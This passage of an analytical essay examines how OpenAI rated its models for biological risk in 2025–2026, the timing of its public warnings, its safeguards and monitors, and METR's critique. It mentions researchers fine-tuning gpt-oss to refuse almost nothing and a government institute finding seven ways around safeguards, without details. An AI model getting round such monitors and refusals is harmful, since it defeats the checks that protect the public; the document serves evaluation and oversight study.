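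The July card said that small steps could carry a model over the threshold, and the August card said that a newer model was still short of it. These statements are compatible because OpenAI lists GPT-5's reasoning version as the successor to o3, not to ChatGPT agent, and the agent still had the higher score on ProtocolQA. But anyone who took the July card to mean that OpenAI's models had crossed the threshold would have had to reconsider in August.

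Readiness is a sensible reason to treat GPT-5 as High, though it concerns the company rather than the model itself. OpenAI updates its models after release, and an update could make GPT-5 more dangerous without the long preparation that precedes a new launch. If the filters and human reviewers are already in place, OpenAI doesn't have to set them up in a hurry.

The same was true of o3, however. OpenAI ran early safeguards on o3 to prepare for its successors but did not rate it High. Readiness therefore explains GPT-5's safeguards better than it explains its High rating. Under the framework, OpenAI can release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, so the rating made safeguards mandatory for GPT-5, whereas OpenAI had used them on o3 by choice.

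The High rating is weak evidence of what GPT-5 can do. Someone who saw only the rating would probably conclude that GPT-5 could help a beginner make a weapon, but OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of that. It thought the model was close to being able to, as it had thought of o3. One practical sign of this in GPT-5's system card is that OpenAI ran separate biology tests on a setting that uses extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning at once, because the ordinary setting was already near the threshold. OpenAI treated both settings as High.

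The rating also doesn't account for safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous the released product was. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks trying to get harmful output from GPT-5 and judged it "qualitatively safer" than o3, which had a lower rating, in a group of risks that included helping novices with weapons.

### The case for acting before proof

Definitive evidence would have taken a long time to get. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent without High safeguards while it waited for the outside laboratory trial with novices, the results would have come about seven months later, and they would have been largely inconclusive and about somewhat older models.

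Underrating a model could also do far more harm than overrating it. If OpenAI treats a harmless model as High, some biologists get vague answers to legitimate questions and the company pays for monitoring it didn't need. A dangerous model treated as harmless may contribute to a great many deaths, which OpenAI can't undo by changing the rating later. A fairly small chance that a model is over the High threshold can therefore be enough to treat it as High, though this doesn't mean that every model should be.

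In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, biosecurity specialist Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for giving the High rating "even without definitive evidence of risk". Teran, a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called this kind of precaution essential for new technologies.

Teran also reported that OpenAI, working with biology and security experts, had concluded that someone trying to make a weapon would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months. This helps the case for precaution because monitors would have many chances to notice a pattern and wouldn't have to judge every question correctly. OpenAI blocked biology requests with no legitimate purpose, gave only general answers to questions that could have both good and bad uses, and answered basic science questions freely. Automated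 systems and human reviewers watched for violations, and OpenAI could suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police.

She praised the approach but was cautious about the results. She asked how well the system would withstand attempts to get around it, how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed fuller access, and how quickly it would catch someone with bad intentions. These questions matter a lot for the argument from precaution, because an early High rating protects people only if the accompanying safeguards work.

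Another worry is that OpenAI chose to take this precaution under its own rules, and outsiders could not require it for the next model. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the AI publication Transformer's observation that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies". OpenAI's disclaimer is also easily lost. The company had written that it lacked definitive evidence, but Semafor's headline reported a warning that the model "raises" the risk, although the article itself said "might".

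### gpt-oss: below High in the same week as GPT-5

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and train it further. OpenAI can't monitor those copies, add safeguards to them later or take them back.

OpenAI researchers therefore tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist material. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

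According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model "did not reach High capability" even after this treatment. For biology, OpenAI gives two main reasons. The model answered written biology questions well but fell short of the indicative thresholds for finding faults in protocols, and it could not work with images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

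o3 did serve as the reference for "below High". Wallace and colleagues wrote in their summary that the hostile version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, and that o3 was itself below High. To make the comparison fair, they used a helpful-only version of o3. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. On SecureBio's four knowledge tests it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI reported in the model card that SecureBio's wider assessment, which also covered longer tasks and questioning by hand, placed it below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

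If o3 was correctly rated below High, then gpt-oss, as a weaker model, was below High too. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 was also a stricter test than comparing it with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI could have done instead. But o3's rating was by then in doubt. OpenAI had described its models of that generation as on the cusp of High, and two days after releasing gpt-oss it treated GPT-5 as High, although SecureBio found GPT-5 about level with o3.

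| Date in 2025 | Model | OpenAI's description | Biology rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Deep research | "on the cusp" | Medium |
| 16 April | o3 | "on the cusp" | Below High |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | An improvement on models "already on the cusp" | Treated as High |
| 5 August | gpt-oss-120b, after hostile fine-tuning | "did not reach High capability" | Below High |
| 7 August | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | "remains on the cusp" | Treated as High |

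If OpenAI had rated o3 High as a precaution in April, it would have been much harder to justify releasing gpt-oss by pointing out that gpt-oss was no better than o3.

The rating would also have had very different consequences for the two kinds of product. OpenAI could treat GPT-5 as High and sell it anyway, behind filters and reviewers. Those protections don't travel with a downloaded model, so a High rating would probably have stopped the release of gpt-oss altogether. OpenAI took the precaution where it cost relatively little and did not take it where it would have cost a product. That pattern should make readers a bit suspicious, but it isn't proof of bad judgement. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a harsher attack than it described for GPT-5, and the model's weakness with protocols was real. (ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 had also scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA, so the same weakness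 hadn't kept them from being treated as High.)

OpenAI's second argument for the release was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. Two of the three models OpenAI used for comparison, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while it was still testing. OpenAI had not given any of the three the same hostile training, so the true gap was probably even smaller.

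This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument in July. It had said that small steps were not reassuring in the case of ChatGPT agent because they add up, yet it treated the small size of the step as a reason to go ahead with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their limitations section. They warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical without any one of them being a clear jump, and said that developers should therefore consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk. They judged gpt-oss acceptable on both, but the warning also applies to their own second argument.

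### The criteria nobody outside could see

The most detailed outside criticism came from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss and sent the company 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI approved the published review after asking METR to remove one reference to an unpublished draft.

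One of the urgent recommendations was that OpenAI set out clear criteria for rating a model High. METR had noticed that o3 scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR thought a model's score on this one test might decide whether it was rated High.

The count of three depends on a baseline that OpenAI had not explained in its system cards. Wallace and colleagues put the expert score on the long-form biorisk questions at about 20%, the same figure OpenAI had used since February in reporting that models scored "above 20%" at every stage. Deep research had therefore already passed an approximate expert baseline when OpenAI issued its first warning.

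OpenAI first told METR that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had set before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. OpenAI had already published an indicative threshold of 36.4% for one test, TroubleshootingBench, and o3 scored below it. OpenAI lists the request for clear criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR classed it as only partially addressed and did not count it as implemented.

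The disagreement matters for the July and August ratings. An outside reviewer had suggested removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, calling the test a "required component" of its assessment. If OpenAI's undisclosed threshold on that test was the median scientist's score, neither ChatGPT agent nor GPT-5 reached it. If the threshold was much lower, o3 may have reached it as well. A threshold between o3's score and ChatGPT agent's would explain the July rating, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the threshold was in that range.

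METR also quoted OpenAI as saying that the process for deciding whether a model is High takes account of "available safeguards", although version 2 of the framework was supposed to consider safeguards separately, after that decision. If safeguards affect the decision, OpenAI's models might have become High in July partly because OpenAI had safeguards ready. But METR may have read too much into the phrase, because the paper on gpt-oss uses almost the same words to describe how OpenAI judges the overall risk of a release, where it makes sense to count safeguards.

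The case that the High rating came too late rests mainly on OpenAI's own statements; METR did not make that argument. Both of OpenAI's reasons for the rating, small gains that add up and readiness for what comes next, already applied to o3 in April, so by the standard it used in August, the company should have applied the High rating three months earlier than it did. The delay in safeguards was shorter, because o3 ran with early versions of them. But OpenAI had told o3's users and outside researchers that the model was below High, and it later gave a High rating to a model it described in the same words.

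### Ratings after August 2025

OpenAI kept the High rating for later reasoning models and gradually extended it to its other models. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published on 5 March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat" the model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had with GPT-5.2.

The biology section of that card omits the sentence about lacking definitive evidence. OpenAI doesn't explain the omission or claim instead that the model had crossed the threshold. The test results had come a little closer to supporting such a claim. Three recent models, including GPT-5.4, scored above the 80% expert consensus on tacit knowledge if refusals counted as correct answers, and below it otherwise. All models still scored below the consensus on ProtocolQA. None of the card's four biology tests involved a novice, so OpenAI had no new published evidence of the kind it had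 said was missing in 2025.

OpenAI is more candid in the cybersecurity section of the same card, where it wrote that it was treating GPT-5.4 as High without being certain that the model had the relevant abilities. The model had passed all three "canary thresholds", test scores that serve as an early alarm, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High. This is a clear rule for when to take a precaution. The biology section has no equivalent, although METR had asked for something like it there.

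High became routine only gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 5 May, described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first of the company's Instant models, which answer faster than its reasoning models, to be treated as High in biology. Two months later OpenAI released three models together and treated them all as High, including the two cheaper ones, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). By then High was in effect the default for a new general-purpose model, and users learned about as little from it as they had from Medium in February 2025. OpenAI still wrote that it was "treating" the models as High.

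OpenAI used firmer words for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training for biology. It wrote that the model's biology and chemistry evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" but fell short of Critical, whereas the 2025 cards had applied the High rating only as a precaution. These results still do not prove that the model helps novices, because a test score is only an indication under the framework.

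## How much notice each statement gave

On 25 February 2025, OpenAI first warned the public that High was near, and on 17 July it first treated a model as High. By that count, the public had 142 days' notice. The figure changes a lot depending on which warning and which event are used, and several choices of each are reasonable.

### Counting to 17 July 2025

The simplest event to count to is the release of ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI announced the High rating that day.

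| Date | Statement | When OpenAI expected High | Which models | Days until 17 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | o1 card | Not stated | None | 224 |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research card | "in the near future" | "our models" | 142 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini card | "in the near future" | "our models" | 92 |
| 18 June 2025 | Post on biology | Not stated | "upcoming AI models" | 29 |

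GPT-5 followed 21 days after ChatGPT agent.

The 224-day figure overstates how much notice OpenAI gave. The o1 card called help for experts a possible "leading indicator" of later developments, but it also said that OpenAI's models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, which most readers would have taken as reassurance. If a hint were enough to count as a warning, the notice would be 308 days, because the o1-preview card of 12 September 2024 has the same hint.

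The o1 card is a better measure of how long the reassurance lasted. Eighty-two days after the card came out, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices. Deep research, one of those models, had already reached Pro subscribers 59 days after the o1 card.

The 82 days are the time between two publications, not a measure of how fast the models improved. The test scores changed less than the wording did. Still, a system card is likely to go out of date within a few months as a guide to what the next model will be able to do.

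OpenAI's April warning repeated the February one, so the 92 days matter mainly to people who had missed the February card.

The June post was probably the first warning the general public had a good chance of seeing. Six months later, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described the biology episode as a warning in June followed by a High model in July. Anyone who remembers it that way will think OpenAI gave 29 days' notice.

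### What a reader could do with each warning

From February onwards, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High threshold. Naming the threshold was the most useful part of the warnings, because readers could look up what kind of help OpenAI was worried about and what safeguards it had promised.

OpenAI said "in the near future" but never gave a date, so its warning could not be proved wrong any time soon. The High rating came 142 days later, but OpenAI could have claimed just as easily that the warning was right if it had taken 400. OpenAI therefore deserves credit for warning people, but not much for forecasting accurately.

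If OpenAI had written in February that a model would probably reach High within six months, people could have checked the forecast, and a public health agency would have had some idea of how urgent the matter was. OpenAI may not have known when the next models would be ready, and a precise date would probably have been wrong, but a rough one like this would have been enough.

OpenAI's post gave no timescale for High, but press coverage in June did. Axios called the riskier models "imminent" in its headline, and Nolan wrote in Fortune that upcoming models would "soon" trigger the High classification. Both words were fair, since ChatGPT agent was released within a month.

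OpenAI didn't name a model either. Heidecke came closest in his Axios interview, with "some of the successors of our o3". That describes GPT-5, which OpenAI listed as o3's successor, better than it describes ChatGPT agent, a tool for browsing websites and making slides. ChatGPT agent came out 29 days after the interview, and GPT-5 came out 50 days after. Someone who took Heidecke literally might have been waiting for the next big reasoning model and been surprised when ChatGPT agent came first.

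When OpenAI issued a similar warning about cybersecurity in December 2025, it again left out the date and the type of model, as Axios noted. But this time it said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High. That is a better warning, even without a date, because readers know to take the next release seriously, whatever the product. If OpenAI had written this about biology in February, readers would have known to look closely at o3 in April.

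### Other events to count to

The date of the High rating is when OpenAI assigned it. Someone worried about misuse may care more about when the public could first use a model that capable, which could be months earlier.

| Event | From the February warning | From the April warning | From the June warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro users get deep research, 2 February 2025 | 23 days too late | 73 days too late | 136 days too late |
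| OpenAI releases o3, 16 April 2025 | 50 days | Same day | 63 days too late |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High, 17 July 2025 | 142 days | 92 days | 29 days |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5 as High, 7 August 2025 | 163 days | 113 days | 50 days |
| Someone proves that a model meets the definition of High | No known end | No known end | No known end |

The case for counting to o3's release is that SecureBio found GPT-5 performed similarly to o3 in biology, according to OpenAI. If o3 already had the capability that SecureBio measured in GPT-5, the public got it on 16 April. The February warning would then have given 50 days' notice, and the June post would have been 63 days late, because customers were already using the capability OpenAI was telling people to expect.

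This doesn't prove that o3 was High, because OpenAI gave GPT-5 the rating mainly to prepare for later updates, and not as a measurement that would also apply to a similar model. 17 July would be the right date if ChatGPT agent's ability to find and combine sources raised the risk to High. But there is little evidence for this, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High.

On a stricter reading, the public had no notice, because deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, was already available when the warning came. OpenAI released it to Pro users on 2 February and extended access to Pro users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area on 5 February, 20 days before the warning.

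The scores give this reading only weak support, because SecureBio's comparison doesn't include the early o3 and there is no other good evidence that deep research matched GPT-5. But OpenAI's own wording makes it hard to dismiss. If being "on the cusp" was enough for a High rating in August, then a model that qualified was already on sale before the first warning.

At the other extreme, one could count the notice period until there is proof that a model has reached High. That would make the notice at least 163 days, because OpenAI itself placed GPT-5 short of the threshold on 7 August. The test results it has published since then don't prove that a model has crossed it either. Counting this way also means that OpenAI seems to have given more notice the longer everyone puts off the decisive experiment.

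OpenAI took 142 days to go from warning to applying its strictest release rules so far. For someone trying to prevent misuse, 50 days is probably the more useful figure, since a person planning harm can use a capable model whatever its rating.

### What OpenAI knew before the public

All of these figures measure notice to the public. OpenAI itself had more notice, because it tests its models while it is still training them. It wrote in its system card for deep research that it ran evaluations "throughout model training and development", and it also tested intermediate versions of o3. According to its June post, the purpose is to get "early and regular snapshots" of what a model can do.

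The cards don't give dates for these results, so it isn't possible to say exactly how far ahead OpenAI was, but a few clues set a minimum.

If the February warning came from the tests OpenAI ran before it launched deep research, the company had at least 165 days' notice before it treated ChatGPT agent as High, 23 days more than the public. In SecureBio's results, one version of o3 is labelled 3 April, 13 days before its release, and one version of GPT-5 is labelled 13 July. If these are the dates on which OpenAI produced those versions, it already had a testable GPT-5 four days before it released ChatGPT agent, and could have foreseen GPT-5's High rating before it announced the agent's.

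In the July card, OpenAI also wrote that its biological and chemical safeguards built on "more than a year of efforts". The work would therefore have begun before 17 July 2024, when OpenAI had not yet released any model that it rated Medium for biology. "Efforts" could include almost any work on biological risk, so the phrase does not show that OpenAI had expected a High model for that long. The company had been studying biological risk since at least the GPT-4 experiment it published in January 2024.

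Before releasing o3, OpenAI also let two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, test the model's biological abilities. The UK institute saw an early version of the safeguards too. OpenAI doesn't give the dates of this access.

Some delay between a test result and a public warning is reasonable, because results from a half-trained model can be misleading and announcing each one would cause many false alarms. The 23-day delay in February is harder to defend. If OpenAI already believed its models were close to High when it started selling deep research, it could have added a sentence saying so to the launch announcement.

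### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI promised in February to invest more in safeguards. By the time o3 came out 50 days later, it had added a monitor for biological and chemical risk, a reasoning model that can block another model's answers. OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that its red teamers, people who try to get harmful answers out of a model, had flagged in about a thousand hours of work. The monitor would have caught all but four of them, or 98.7%.

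The test replayed old conversations, whereas a real attacker who gets blocked can try something else. OpenAI said it relied on human monitoring for such attempts. The result also fell short of the near perfection Heidecke called for two months later.

OpenAI published its plan on 18 June, 113 days after the first warning. The safety and security committee of the company's board had reviewed the approach.

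The OpenAI card for ChatGPT agent shows some of what changed between April and July. Without the monitor, o4-mini responded safely 77.9% of the time to difficult prompts written by red teamers with relevant doctorates, and a near-final version of the agent did so 87.9% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards on o3, and over four rounds it found seven general ways around them that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI says it fixed all seven before release.

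OpenAI made less progress in testing whether its models had actually reached High. In February it had also promised harder tests, closer to real-world risks. The July card added SecureBio's assessment and longer sessions with experts, but the four sets of biology questions were the same as in April. TroubleshootingBench, the new test based on unpublished laboratory procedures, appeared with GPT-5 in August, three weeks after the first High rating.

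In July, OpenAI published a comparison of novices with and without a model, apparently its first since GPT-4o. People without a background in biosafety took one-hour written quizzes about two known threats, one quiz with ordinary online resources and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on one threat was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other threat, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and did not find one.

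This tested the product with safeguards, so a novice's low score might just mean that the agent refused to help. OpenAI reasonably used the result to argue that the safeguards worked, but it can't show whether the underlying model had reached High.

### OpenAI chose both dates

A sceptic could say that these intervals measure only OpenAI's decisions. The company decided when to publish a warning, what to release and when to apply the High rating. It could have lengthened the notice by delaying ChatGPT agent until the autumn, without changing what the model could do. It could also have cut the notice from 142 days to 50 by rating o3 High in April. A company that says it expects to rate a model High soon, and then does so, is carrying out a plan as much as making a correct prediction.

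Companies also have an incentive to warn first and apply a High rating once their safeguards are ready, because an early warning makes a company look responsible and requires little of it, while a High rating brings obligations. OpenAI's record fits that pattern, but it also fits a company that was honestly unsure and became more cautious over time.

This criticism is right about the number. The 142 days are not a sound basis for estimating how fast AI is improving in biology or how long the next such interval will be.

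Outsiders could still use the warnings to prepare, since most of what they could do didn't depend on why OpenAI had picked a particular date. In February OpenAI suggested better physical security for dangerous materials, and in June it added stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA and systems that detect new pathogens earlier. These measures would help against any capable model, including one from a company that publishes no warnings, so a laboratory that improved its security in March 2025 would not have wasted its money even if OpenAI had never rated a model High.

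The reply is stronger for the February warning than for the June one, because June's 29 days' notice was too short for most institutions to do much beyond holding a meeting. OpenAI planned a biodefence summit in July for government researchers and non-profit groups. Even February's 142 days' notice was not long. The independent laboratory trial with novices took more than seven months from its first session to its published results, so a team that began the same trial on the day of the February warning would still have been working on it when ChatGPT agent came out.
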